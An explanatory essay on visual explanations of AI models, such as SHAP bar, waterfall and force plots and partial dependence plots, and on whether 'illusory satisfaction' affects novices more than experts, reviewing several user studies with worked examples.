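# Illusory satisfaction with visual explanations of AI models, and how novices and experts differ

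## What is a visual explanation, and who counts as an expert?

A visual explanation is a chart, heat map or other graphic that shows why an AI model gave a particular output. A bank's software might put a coloured bar beside each fact about a loan applicant to show whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. A hospital's software might lay a heat map over an X-ray. A textual explanation gives the same kind of information in sentences, and a hybrid explanation combines the two. All three belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models understandable.

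Users often like visual explanations and feel better informed after seeing one. Illusory satisfaction means liking an explanation, or feeling informed by it, without understanding the model well enough to justify this. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, used the phrase when summarising a 2021 experiment by Szymanski and colleagues, and treated illusory satisfaction as a problem that affects novices more than experts. That claim is hard to assess because the displays are easy to misread and researchers use both "expert" and "understanding" in several senses.

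### Explaining a model after the fact

Some models need no separate explanation. A short decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions, and anyone can trace the path from an applicant's details to the result. Liao and Varshney contrast such directly interpretable models with opaque ones, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) trained an opaque model to predict loan defaults. It had only seven inputs but combined the votes of 100 decision trees. A person can read any one of those trees, but nobody can keep all 100 in mind and work out their combined vote.

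Developers choose opaque models because they often predict better, need less preparatory work or come ready-made, though Liao and Varshney note that simpler models can do about as well on well-structured data with meaningful inputs. Once a developer has chosen an opaque model, any explanation has to come from a second procedure run after training, which researchers call post hoc explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe the result as an "explanation model", a simpler stand-in that approximates the original. Building the stand-in does not change the original model's accuracy, but the stand-in can leave out unusual cases or misdescribe what the original computes. A user can therefore read the visual explanation correctly and still misunderstand the model.

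Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as an applicant's risk score of 60%. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole, and developers sometimes produce one by training a small decision tree to imitate the opaque model's predictions. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) report a common view that local explanations overwhelm novices less. But Chromik and colleagues point out that many systems supply only local explanations and leave users to infer the model's overall behaviour. Even accurate explanations of several loan decisions may not be enough to predict the next one.

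### The main displays

Most of the charts in this literature draw feature attributions. A feature is one input to the model, such as income or age, and a feature attribution is a number for each input that states how much it raised or lowered the output. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, is among the most popular ways to compute these numbers. Its stand-in for the model is a plain sum:

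output = base value + attribution of feature 1 + attribution of feature 2 + …

The base value is the model's prediction when no features are known, in practice usually its average output over a set of reference cases. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* illustrates the sum with a flat that a model prices at €300,000, when the average prediction is €310,000. The nearby park might contribute €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the storey nothing, and a ban on cats minus €50,000. These contributions add up to minus €10,000, the difference between the flat's predicted price and the average prediction.

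SHAP's *bar plot* has one bar for each feature. The local version shows the attributions for a single prediction. In the global version, the length of a bar is the average size of that feature's attributions over many predictions, ignoring plus and minus signs. A long global bar for income therefore shows that income matters to the model, but not whether a high income raises or lowers the risk.

A waterfall plot shows the same local numbers as a running total. It starts from the base value at the bottom, and each row moves the total to the right in red or to the left in blue until it reaches the model's output. The documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot* uses a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A newcomer could easily misread the scale, because for this type of model the software plots log-odds by default rather than probabilities. Log-odds are the logarithm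 of the odds, so zero means an even chance and a negative total means a probability below 50%. The software also merges the smallest contributions into one row when the chart would otherwise have more than ten rows.

A force plot lays the contributions end to end in one horizontal band, with red segments for features that raise the output and blue segments for those that lower it. The SHAP readme presents it as another way to visualise the explanation in the waterfall plot. An experiment that compares the two displays on the same prediction therefore varies the drawing while keeping the numbers fixed.

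For images, the usual display is a saliency map, a heat map that marks the regions a method identifies as influential. Mohseni and colleagues describe two common approaches. One alters parts of the image and records how the output changes, while the other uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. LIME, an attribution method older than SHAP, uses the first approach. As Lundberg and Lee explain, it divides the image into patches, replaces some of them with the average of the neighbouring pixels, and fits a weight to each patch. The resulting heat map is much like a bar plot, with patches for features and colours for bars. It shows where the influential pixels are, but the viewer still has to guess what the model picked up there, which could be the edge of a tumour or a label the hospital printed in the corner.

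### A worked example, and how people misread it

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes with each addition, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

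Suppose an applicant missed a payment in the past year and recently started a new job, and a bank's model uses these two warning signs to predict the risk of default. The model gives a risk of 10% with neither sign, 20% with either one alone, and 60% with both.

The signs can join in two orders. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. If it comes second, after the new job, it raises the risk by 40 points, from 20% to 60%. The Shapley value of the missed payment is the average of these two changes, 25 points. The same calculation gives 25 points for the new job. The two values sum to 50 points, the full rise from 10% to 60%, and the bar plot shows two bars of equal length.

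Now suppose the missed payment turns out to be a clerical error. Someone looking at the chart will naturally subtract 25 points from 60% and expect the model to give a risk of 35%. The correct figure is 20%, the risk for an applicant with only a new job, so the risk falls by 40 points. If the bank lends to anyone below 30%, a loan officer who trusts the subtraction will expect the model to reject an applicant it would accept.

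The error comes from an interaction, meaning that the two signs together have a larger effect than their separate effects added up. Each sign alone adds 10 points. The remaining 30 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation splits them equally, 15 to each sign. Nothing in the bars records that this happened. A second invented model, in which the signs do not interact at all, produces the same chart:

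| | Model with the interaction | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither sign | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with one sign | 20% | 35% |
| Risk with both signs | 60% | 60% |
| Bar for each sign | 25 points | 25 points |
| Risk after removing one sign | 20% | 35% |

The reader who answered 35% described the model in the right-hand column. That reader could not have worked out from the bars which of the two models the bank was using, however carefully they looked.

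Specialists know about this, and *Shapley Values* warns that an attribution is an average over combinations of features, not the change from removing one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) states more exactly that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that go into the average. In the loan example, that effect is one of two contributions. With ten features, each bar averages over 512 combinations of the other nine.

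Even the direction of a bar can mislead. Kumar and colleagues construct a model with a single input x and a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2 and receives an attribution of +2. Because 2 is the maximum, any change in x would lower the score, but the person might reasonably conclude from the positive attribution that a higher x would raise it. SHAP's documentation includes a similar example from income data, in which one person's capital gain of $2,174 sharply reduces their predicted chance of a high income. The waterfall plot cannot show how a different gain would have changed the prediction, so the documentation also uses a scatter plot of many people, in which small gains lower the prediction more than no gain at all.

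Shapley values also depend on what it means for a feature to be "absent". Lundberg and Lee proved that they are the only attributions of this additive form that meet three conditions: they sum to the output, they give nothing to absent features, and they never shrink for a feature whose contribution has grown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof takes the treatment of absent features as given, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) sets out several treatments that lead to different values. The loan example treated each sign as absent by comparing the applicant with someone who had neither. Suppose we instead compare the applicant with past applicants, half of whom had missed a payment and half of whom had a new job, with no link between the two. For the same model and applicant, the base value becomes the average risk of 27.5%, and each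 bar shrinks from 25 points to 16.25.

The arithmetic is correct in all these cases. A Shapley value divides a prediction among the model's inputs, but many people who look at the chart want to know what would happen if something changed.

### Three kinds of expertise

In studies of explanations, "novice" and "expert" can refer to at least three kinds of knowledge, and a person may have any of them without the others.

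An AI expert understands machine learning, knows that a collection of decision trees can combine features, and might suspect an interaction behind two equal bars. A domain expert, such as a radiologist or an experienced loan officer, knows the subject matter, can judge whether a missed payment ought to matter, and may notice when a model relies on something absurd. A third, more basic skill is reading charts, which includes knowing where a bar starts, what the axis measures and what red stands for. A person may have one kind of knowledge without the others, as when a radiologist has never seen a log-odds axis or an engineer who reads waterfall plots every day can't tell whether a shadow on a lung is worrying.

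The classifications in the literature do not follow these lines neatly. Mohseni and colleagues sort users into AI novices, data experts and AI experts, but their "data experts" include both data scientists and domain experts, which puts a statistician and a cardiologist in the same group. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, do better by separating knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis. They ask researchers to report all three, which is reasonable given that their own table lists no particular user expertise for at least a dozen studies. Of the three, data analysis is the closest to chart reading, but it is much broader, since many people who have never run a statistical test can read a bar chart.

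The type of expertise matters whenever an experiment reports that experts did better. Comparing radiologists with members of the public mainly tests subject knowledge and reveals little about the effect of machine learning expertise. Some of the difference may also come from chart reading, because doctors have spent years with graphs and statistics. Likewise, a "lay user" in one study may lack expertise only in AI and be highly skilled in the subject at hand.

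### Four things that studies measure

Four outcomes also need separate definitions. Preference or satisfaction is how much people like an explanation, which researchers usually measure with ratings or by asking people to choose among several displays. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the model. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions that have right answers, such as what risk the bank's model would give without the missed payment. Performance on the real task is whether the loan officer makes better lending decisions with the display than without it, which includes rejecting the model's advice when it is wrong rather than following it, an error called overreliance.

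A loan officer who likes the bar chart and rates their own understanding at six out of seven, but then wrongly answers 35%, has illusory satisfaction. A colleague who gives the same ratings and correctly answers 20% has good reason to be satisfied, at least on this question. A study that collects only ratings cannot distinguish between the two.

Researchers have not always kept these measures separate. In a table of ways to assess how well users understand a model, Mohseni and colleagues include both rating-scale questionnaires and tests in which users predict the model's output. Chromik and colleagues object to relying on one-off ratings, which give people little reason to reflect on what they know. They worry about the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate their understanding of how something works until they have to explain or apply it.

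Good answers on a test do not guarantee good decisions either. Liao and Varshney draw on Buçinca and colleagues, who found that artificial test tasks can be a misleading guide to how an explanation will perform in real use. In one common task of this kind, people predict the model's output. A loan officer who understands the model may correctly predict that it will give 20%, but needs to know something about borrowers to judge whether 20% is sensible. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a clear model with few features became better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

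## Do lay users understand less from the charts they prefer?

*Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) provides the main evidence that lay users understand less from the charts they prefer. The researchers gave experts and lay users visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions and found that the two groups differed strongly in how well they understood them. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but did worse with them than with the text, a statistically significant difference. The researchers then built a hybrid explanation to close the gap.

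Two years later, Szymanski and a partly different team returned to this result in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that lay users can misinterpret certain complex explanations and still prefer them to simpler ones, which they attributed to cognitive biases. This claim is narrower than "people learn less from charts" because it covers only some complex explanations. A chart with four bars might well be easier to follow than a sentence listing four numbers.

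### The chart behind the finding

The chart these lay users saw was probably a partial dependence plot, because *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, a 2022 literature review, cites the experiment for a hybrid explanation that pairs such a plot with documentation. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as a single feature changes.

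To draw such a plot for the loan model, a developer takes a set of past applicants, changes their records so that none of them missed a payment, and averages the predicted risks. The developer then changes the records so that all of them missed a payment and averages again. Suppose, as before, that half of these applicants have a new job. With no missed payments, half have a predicted risk of 10% and half have 20%, so the average is 15%. With missed payments, the risks are 20% and 60%, so the average is 40% and the plot rises by 25 percentage points. For a feature with many possible values, such as income, the developer repeats the step for each value and joins the averages into a curve.

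No applicant in the data faces the average rise of 25 points. A missed payment adds 40 points for an applicant with a new job and 10 points for an applicant without one. As Liao and Varshney note, partial dependence plots leave out interactions between features. A lay user can therefore go wrong either by misreading the axes or by reading the 25 points correctly and applying them to a particular applicant. Someone who gives the same figure in a sentence can add the words "on average". That might explain some of the advantage of text in the 2021 experiment, although trouble reading the axes would have produced the same result.

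### From preference to "illusory satisfaction"

Liao and Varshney wrote only one sentence about the 2021 experiment, saying that AI novices "had less performance gain" from explanations than experts and were "more likely to have illusory satisfaction". This differs considerably from what Szymanski and colleagues say about their own result.

A lay user may prefer a chart because it is quicker to look at or nicer, while knowing that the text was clearer, so a preference alone doesn't show illusory satisfaction. Szymanski and colleagues' 2023 account of the experiment discusses preference and misinterpretation but doesn't mention satisfaction. A preference also doesn't show "illusory understanding", the term Liao and Varshney use elsewhere in their chapter for people overestimating how much an explanation has taught them.

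To show that an explanation produces a "performance gain", a researcher has to compare people who had the explanation with people who had none. Lay users who do worse with a chart than with text may still do better with the chart than with no explanation.

Liao and Varshney call the non-experts "AI novices", whereas Szymanski and colleagues call them "lay users". In their 2023 paper, Szymanski and colleagues distinguish lay users from both AI experts and domain experts, so a lay user knows neither machine learning nor the subject matter. If lay users do worse than experts, either gap could be responsible. Liao and Varshney's wording attributes the difference to knowledge of AI, but comparing lay users with experts cannot establish that on its own.

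*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, repeats the chapter's sentence almost word for word as its first example of the general rule that expert users gain more from explanations than novices. Both sentences describe the same experiment, so they don't count as separate evidence.

### How a group can prefer the worse format when nobody in it does

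There is a further problem with inferring an illusion from a preference and a test score, and it applies to any experiment that compares group averages. Imagine 100 lay users who try a chart and a text. Sixty of them are comfortable with charts. They prefer the chart and answer 70% of the questions correctly with either format. The other forty struggle with charts, know it, and prefer the text:

| | 60 people who prefer the chart | 40 people who prefer the text | All 100 |
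|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the chart | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Correct answers with the text | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The group prefers the chart, 60 to 40, but does much worse with it, 54% to 70%. A researcher could truthfully report that the group prefers the format it understands less, even though everyone in the table chose a format that works at least as well for them as the other.

To rule this out, a researcher has to check whether the same people who chose the chart did worse with it. A finding about "lay users" as a group is not enough.

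### A preference without a stronger feeling of understanding

A similar mismatch appeared in an experiment on book recommendations, but the details suggest that it is not an illusion peculiar to novices. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024), 66 people picked the set of ten books closest to their taste. A recommender then suggested another book, and each participant saw three explanations of the suggestion in random order.

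The textual explanation was one sentence stating, for example, that the recommender had chosen *Howl's Moving Castle* because it was similar to three books the person had read. The second explanation was a network graph. Each dot was a book, coloured by characteristics such as genre, and a line joined any two books with readers in common. The third was a SHAP chart of the features that had contributed most to the recommendation.

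The graph was the favourite, with 29 of the 66 participants ranking it first, 24 second and 13 last. Delarue and colleagues call the 29 a majority, but they were only 44% of participants. However, the text scored higher than the graph on the study's measure of "objective understanding" (p = 0.046, so a difference this large would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty). The SHAP chart's score did not differ significantly from either.

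Participants also rated how well they understood why they had received the recommendation and whether they could work out how the system operated internally. These ratings did not differ significantly between the three explanations. If the graph had given people an illusion of understanding, they should have rated their understanding higher with it. Either people liked the graph best for some other reason, or it increased their feeling of understanding too little for a study of 66 people to detect.

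The measure of objective understanding is doubtful. Participants rated three statements about how the recommender worked, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to books the person had chosen before. The textual explanation had just given this reason in nearly the same words. The graph showed both shared readers and shared characteristics, and participants had to decide for themselves which had led to the recommendation. Text may have scored higher only because participants remembered the sentence. The study did not ask them to predict what the recommender would suggest to a different reader, which would have been a much better test of understanding.

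Delarue and colleagues also split the participants by how familiar they said they were with AI, into 23 experts, 32 people in the middle and 11 non-experts. The text scored significantly higher than the graph among the experts, but there was no significant difference among the non-experts. Delarue and colleagues contrast this with the 2021 experiment, in which lay users did better with text.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because 11 people are too few to show much. When 11 people each try two formats, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.9 standard deviations or larger, which is a very big effect for this kind of research. The study could therefore have missed it if the non-experts had the same problem as the lay users of 2021.

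The experts' result is harder to dismiss. They scored lower with the graph than with the text, yet they seem to have shared the general liking for the graph, since their rankings of the three formats did not differ detectably from everyone else's. Delarue and colleagues suggest that experts have preconceived ideas about how recommenders work, and that a detailed display is more likely to contradict those ideas than a vague sentence. This explanation is speculative, but if liking the less effective format were mainly a novice's problem, experts should have been the least likely to have it.

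Delarue and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 people about a simpler version of the graph, which connected readers to the books they had read. The experts called it "very easily interpretable", but even they needed a few seconds to work out which readers were similar, and some could not tell how close they themselves were to the other readers. The two non-experts mostly ignored the lines and judged the recommended book by its author or genre. One participant considered the book relevant because they knew and liked the author, but saw no connection to what the graph showed. Someone like this could rate the explanation highly without having used it.

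### People do not always prefer charts

More than half of the participants in Delarue and colleagues' study ranked the SHAP chart last, behind the graph and the text. Participants also found it less usable than either. The graph is also a visual explanation, so a general liking for pictures cannot explain the rankings. Earlier work on recommenders had found sentences more persuasive than several visual formats, which is partly why Delarue and colleagues worded their text as they did.

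*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) describes an experiment in which crowd workers rated the usefulness of answers from conversational question-answering systems. The answers came with text explanations, visual explanations or no explanation. Average ratings did not differ between text and visual explanations, and answers without explanations received the highest ratings, apparently because the workers did not find the explanations worth the extra reading.

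However, workers found the answers more useful with visuals only when the explanations were accurate; when they were noisy, workers found text more useful. This may be because people notice faults more readily in a chart than in a fluent sentence. If so, text would be more likely to leave people satisfied with a bad explanation, which is the opposite of the usual worry. But a faulty chart may also just be more tiring to look at, and usefulness ratings cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

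### The same numbers drawn in three ways

Studies that compare text with charts usually vary the content as well as the format. In the book experiment, the one-sentence explanation named three similar books, while the graph showed the reader's books with their characteristics and shared readers. Any difference in understanding could come from the amount of information.

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* by drawing the same kind of SHAP values as a bar plot, a waterfall plot or a force plot. Their two experiments can show whether people feel better informed by charts they understand less well, but not whether sentences work better than charts, because they included no textual explanation.

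For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 267 participants online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The model predicted house prices around Boston from 12 features, including the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant used two of the three displays, one for each of two houses. With each display, they answered nine questions and then rated how informative it had been. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four about whether a feature had a positive or negative effect, and three about the combined effect of several features.

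Collaris and colleagues expected the waterfall and force plots to do better than the bar plot, because these displays show how the contributions add up to the prediction. They reported their results in log-odds, which can be converted into the chance that a typical participant answered a question correctly:

| Type of question | Bar plot | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
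| Whether a feature's effect is positive or negative | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| The combined effect of several features | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The bar and waterfall plots did not differ significantly on any type of question. Participants did worse with the force plot on the first and third types. But scores varied much less between plots than between types of question. Most people could pick out the most important features from any of the plots, and on everything else a typical participant was right about half the time.

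Some of the low scores in the second row come from two of the four questions, which asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP values don't provide this information, as the loan example showed, but Collaris and colleagues found that 91% of participants still expected the price to go up or down. They suspect that people relied on common sense, since a higher crime rate ought to make a house cheaper. That may be true of houses in Boston, but it doesn't show how the model behaves.

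Other low scores are probably due to the wording of the test. One question in the third row asked for the smallest set of features that would bring the price above a certain value. If it had asked for any such set, 52% of participants would have been right. When Collaris and colleagues left out this question and one of the two about an increase in a feature, their comparison of the displays barely changed.

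### Feeling informed and being right

People in this experiment rated how informative they found each display, which is more relevant to illusory satisfaction than a ranking of formats. They found the force plot less informative than the bar plot, and their scores with it were also about six percentage points lower over the whole test. Those who found a display more informative tended to answer more questions correctly, which is the opposite of what one would expect if satisfaction were generally illusory.

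A correlation between how well people think they understand a chart and how well they score does not show that they judge their understanding accurately, however. If everyone overestimated their score by 30 points, a person who scored 60% would believe they had scored 90%, and a person who scored 40% would believe they had scored 70%. The correlation would be perfect even though both were overconfident. In Collaris and colleagues' experiment, the ratings were on a five-point scale of agreement, which can't be directly compared with the number of correct answers, so we can't tell how many participants were overconfident. That 91% drew a conclusion the chart could not support suggests that quite a few were.

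Participants rated separately how informative and how effective each display was, but the two ratings correlated above 0.9. Most people seem to have formed a single overall impression of each chart and reported it twice. This lends some support to Liao and Varshney, since it suggests that liking a display and feeling informed by it may not be very different in practice. In the book experiment, however, people preferred the graph without reporting that they understood more.

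A second experiment, with 279 new participants, tested whether SHAP's default designs had caused the difficulties. The researchers redrew the waterfall plot to run from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions from the left to the right, where people are more used to seeing them. Neither change produced a notable improvement.

In the second experiment, the force plot did not do much worse than the others. Even in the first, its disadvantage disappeared among people who had already spent a few minutes using another display. Collaris and colleagues conclude that the force plot was "consistently worse" and recommend avoiding it, which seems a bit strong given these results. Their preference for the plain bar plot has better support, because the waterfall plot is more complicated and showed no clear benefit across 546 people.

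The researchers combined both experiments to examine differences between people. Participants who reported knowing more about AI found the displays more informative but got slightly fewer answers right. Those who rated their own cognitive skill higher also found every display more informative, but they did not do better overall.

These effects are small, the sample consisted of graduates, and the researchers did not recruit machine learning professionals as a separate group. Still, participants who thought they knew more about AI felt better informed without scoring higher, which is what illusory satisfaction would look like. This pattern did not appear among those who thought they knew less.

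### Why the results disagree

None of the later experiments is similar enough to the 2021 one to confirm or refute its result. They used different charts, tested different things and defined expertise differently. Any of these differences could explain why lay users had particular trouble with charts in one experiment but not in the others.

The choice of chart may matter most. To read a partial dependence plot, a person has to relate a value on one axis to an average on the other and remember that the curve is about only one feature. To find the most important feature in a bar plot, they only have to look for the longest bar. People without much practice may well do badly with the first chart and well with the second, and "visual explanation" is too broad a category to predict how well they will understand either one.

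The difficulty of the questions matters nearly as much. Collaris and colleagues would have concluded that people understand SHAP charts well if they had asked only which features mattered most, and that almost nobody understands them if they had asked only what happens when a feature increases.

Some questions also suit one format better than another. A sentence works well for saying that a missed payment raised the predicted risk, but a curve shows much more clearly how the risk changes over fifty levels of income. Asking mostly about the direction of single effects therefore favors text, while asking mostly about overall patterns favors charts, even if the experimenter intends a fair comparison.

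Skill in reading charts is an obvious possible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. In Collaris and colleagues' experiments, people who said they were more familiar with visualisations did no better, and the more complicated displays suited them no better. But every participant had a degree, and people are not always good judges of their own skills. An experiment that included a wider range of education and tested chart reading directly might give a different answer. Delarue and colleagues also recruited mainly from a university and an online forum for survey enthusiasts, and they supplied a short guide to reading each display. Neither sample provides much evidence about people who find graphs difficult.

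Differences in who counts as an expert also make these results harder to interpret. Delarue and colleagues sorted people by how familiar they said they were with AI, and Collaris and colleagues also relied on self-reports, so a confident amateur would count as knowledgeable in both studies. Such a person might feel informed by a chart but misread it, which could explain some of the results that seem to count against experts.

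The stakes probably do not explain the disagreement, because they were low in all the studies. Szymanski and colleagues describe the earlier research on hybrid explanations for lay users, including their own, as limited to low-stakes settings such as music and news. Later participants looked at book suggestions and the prices of houses they were not going to buy. With so little to lose, people may not have bothered to study a difficult chart. A patient deciding about treatment might look harder, or might be more anxious and understand even less, but experiments on books or house prices cannot show which.

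## How can a feeling of understanding be shown to be false?

Ratings of understanding and test scores have no common unit, as in Collaris and colleagues' experiments, so comparing them can't show directly whether someone is overconfident. Few researchers collect both. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations tended to raise perceived understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding. This is consistent with an illusion but doesn't establish one, because most of the ratings and test scores came from different studies, with different displays and different people. The survey's overview lists 22 studies that measured perceived understanding and 25 that tested it, and only nine are on both lists.

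A feeling of understanding has no unit of measurement, so researchers have tested it in three ways. Some ask people to rate their understanding before and after a test, some compare real explanations with empty ones, and some ask for confidence as a percentage and subtract the percentage of correct answers.

### Rate, explain, rate again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a procedure that makes people examine their own knowledge. The later paper *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the steps. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, with each step causing the next. After that, they answered a question that required knowledge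 of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. If they had only been generally overconfident, their ratings should have dropped by about the same amount for all of these. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Their procedure compares each person's rating with that person's earlier one, so the researcher doesn't have to decide what test score should correspond to a rating of five.

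Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to their model of loan defaults. Participants played a private lender and saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's predicted risk of default for each. Shading in SHAP's usual red and blue showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction, and pointing at a cell showed the exact number. Participants could also load other requests or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

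Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, did this on a video call with a moderator. Another 107 crowd workers, whom the researchers required to have a degree, worked alone. All of them learned what the ratings meant: at level 1 they could name the model's inputs, at level 4 they understood the relative importance of the inputs, and at level 7 they understood how much each value contributed and how values interacted. They rated themselves after each stage:

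| Average rating after | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | (stage left out) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test questions, participants had to say which of five bands an applicant's predicted risk fell into, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they had to pick which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group got 2.85 of the eight right on average and the crowd workers 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86, so they had learned something from the table, but not much. By the end, 25 of the 40 moderated participants and 77 of the 107 crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the table.

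Writing an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings of their own understanding but did not significantly change the crowd workers' ratings. The crowd workers spent less time on it, about seven minutes compared with eleven, so the exercise may only expose gaps in people's knowledge if they put some effort into it. Answering the test questions did not significantly lower either group's ratings, even though people got about two-thirds of the answers wrong. Their ratings fell only after they saw their results.

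The SHAP shading cannot have caused most of the drop in the crowd workers' ratings. They rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions. Their ratings rose by 0.42 after they saw the shaded table, then fell by 1.11, to well below where they had started. Even the rise may not be entirely due to the shading, because everyone saw the plain table first and so had spent longer with the model by the second rating.

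### Does a drop prove an illusion?

A lower second rating shows that people changed their minds, but their first rating may have been accurate. After exploring the table, participants rated themselves only a little above level 4, which meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs. But to put an applicant in the correct band on the test, they needed a good idea of how much each value contributed and how the values interacted, which was the definition of level 7. Someone who correctly rated themselves at level 4 could therefore fail most of the test and then lower their rating out of disappointment.

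Some of the results fit this account. Crowd workers tended to lower their ratings even if they had answered five of the eight questions correctly, more than twice the number expected from guessing. Chromik and colleagues infer that these people had expected to do better. That is probably true, but people can expect too much of themselves on an unfamiliar test because they don't know how hard it is.

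However, at the end participants saw their score along with the model's prediction for every applicant in the test and the SHAP values behind it, so they could work out what they had missed. The definitions of the levels had also stayed the same, and both groups finished below level 4. Discovering that they had ignored a decisive input gives someone a good reason to decide that they don't know which inputs matter most, which a low score on a hard test does not.

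The researchers could have helped settle this by asking questions that matched level 4, such as which of two inputs mattered more to the model, and checking whether people who rated themselves at 4 answered correctly. Most participants in Collaris and colleagues' experiment could answer questions like this from a bar plot, so the original ratings may have been fairer than the drop suggests.

Ratings can also fall for reasons unrelated to the examination. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their understanding of six devices, including a zip, a helicopter and a quartz watch. Some participants then explained one of the devices, while others copied out a description of a bedroom, and everyone rated all six again. Copying lowered ratings by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. Explaining lowered them by 0.36 points for the device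 participants had explained and by 0.44 for the other five.

Rating the same thing twice therefore seems to produce part of the drop by itself. It can't explain much of the drop that Chromik and colleagues found, because the crowd workers' ratings hardly moved over three stages and then fell by a full point when the workers saw their results. The drop for unexplained devices is a harder problem, because someone who gives a helicopter a lower rating after struggling to explain a zip has become more modest in general, rather than discovered a gap in their knowledge of helicopters. If the same people tried a chart and a text, failing to explain what they had learned from the chart could lower their ratings of the text too, so it would be safer to give the two formats to different people.

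The wording of the question also matters. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If people first rate how well they can use something and later how well they know its mechanism, both ratings may be honest even if they differ. Chromik and colleagues reduced this risk by defining the levels in advance. People can similarly confuse a model with its explanation, so *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* distinguishes understanding the explanation from understanding the model.

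The drop, whatever its cause, is not evidence about how novices differ from experts or how pictures differ from words. Chromik and colleagues had no expert group, and most of their participants said they had no practical knowledge of AI. All the participants saw the same shaded table, and none received the same information in sentences.

### Real explanations against empty ones

If people are as satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing as with an informative one, the information probably contributes little to their satisfaction. Researchers call these empty explanations "placebic", after the placebo pills in drug trials.

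Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea of placebic explanations from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library's copy machine to let the researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

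Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in IT an app that recommended meals, and asked them to plan a diet for their mother. Ten received no explanations, and ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten learned that the app used their mother's age, weight and height to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

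Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results, compared with six in the group with real explanations and two in the group with none. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did. This is weak evidence that an empty explanation can change what people do, because a split as uneven as four to none between two groups of ten would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

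The experiment also can't show that anyone's feeling of understanding was false. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so participants had nothing to be right or wrong about. The real explanations may also have been nearly as uninformative as the empty ones, which would explain the similar ratings.

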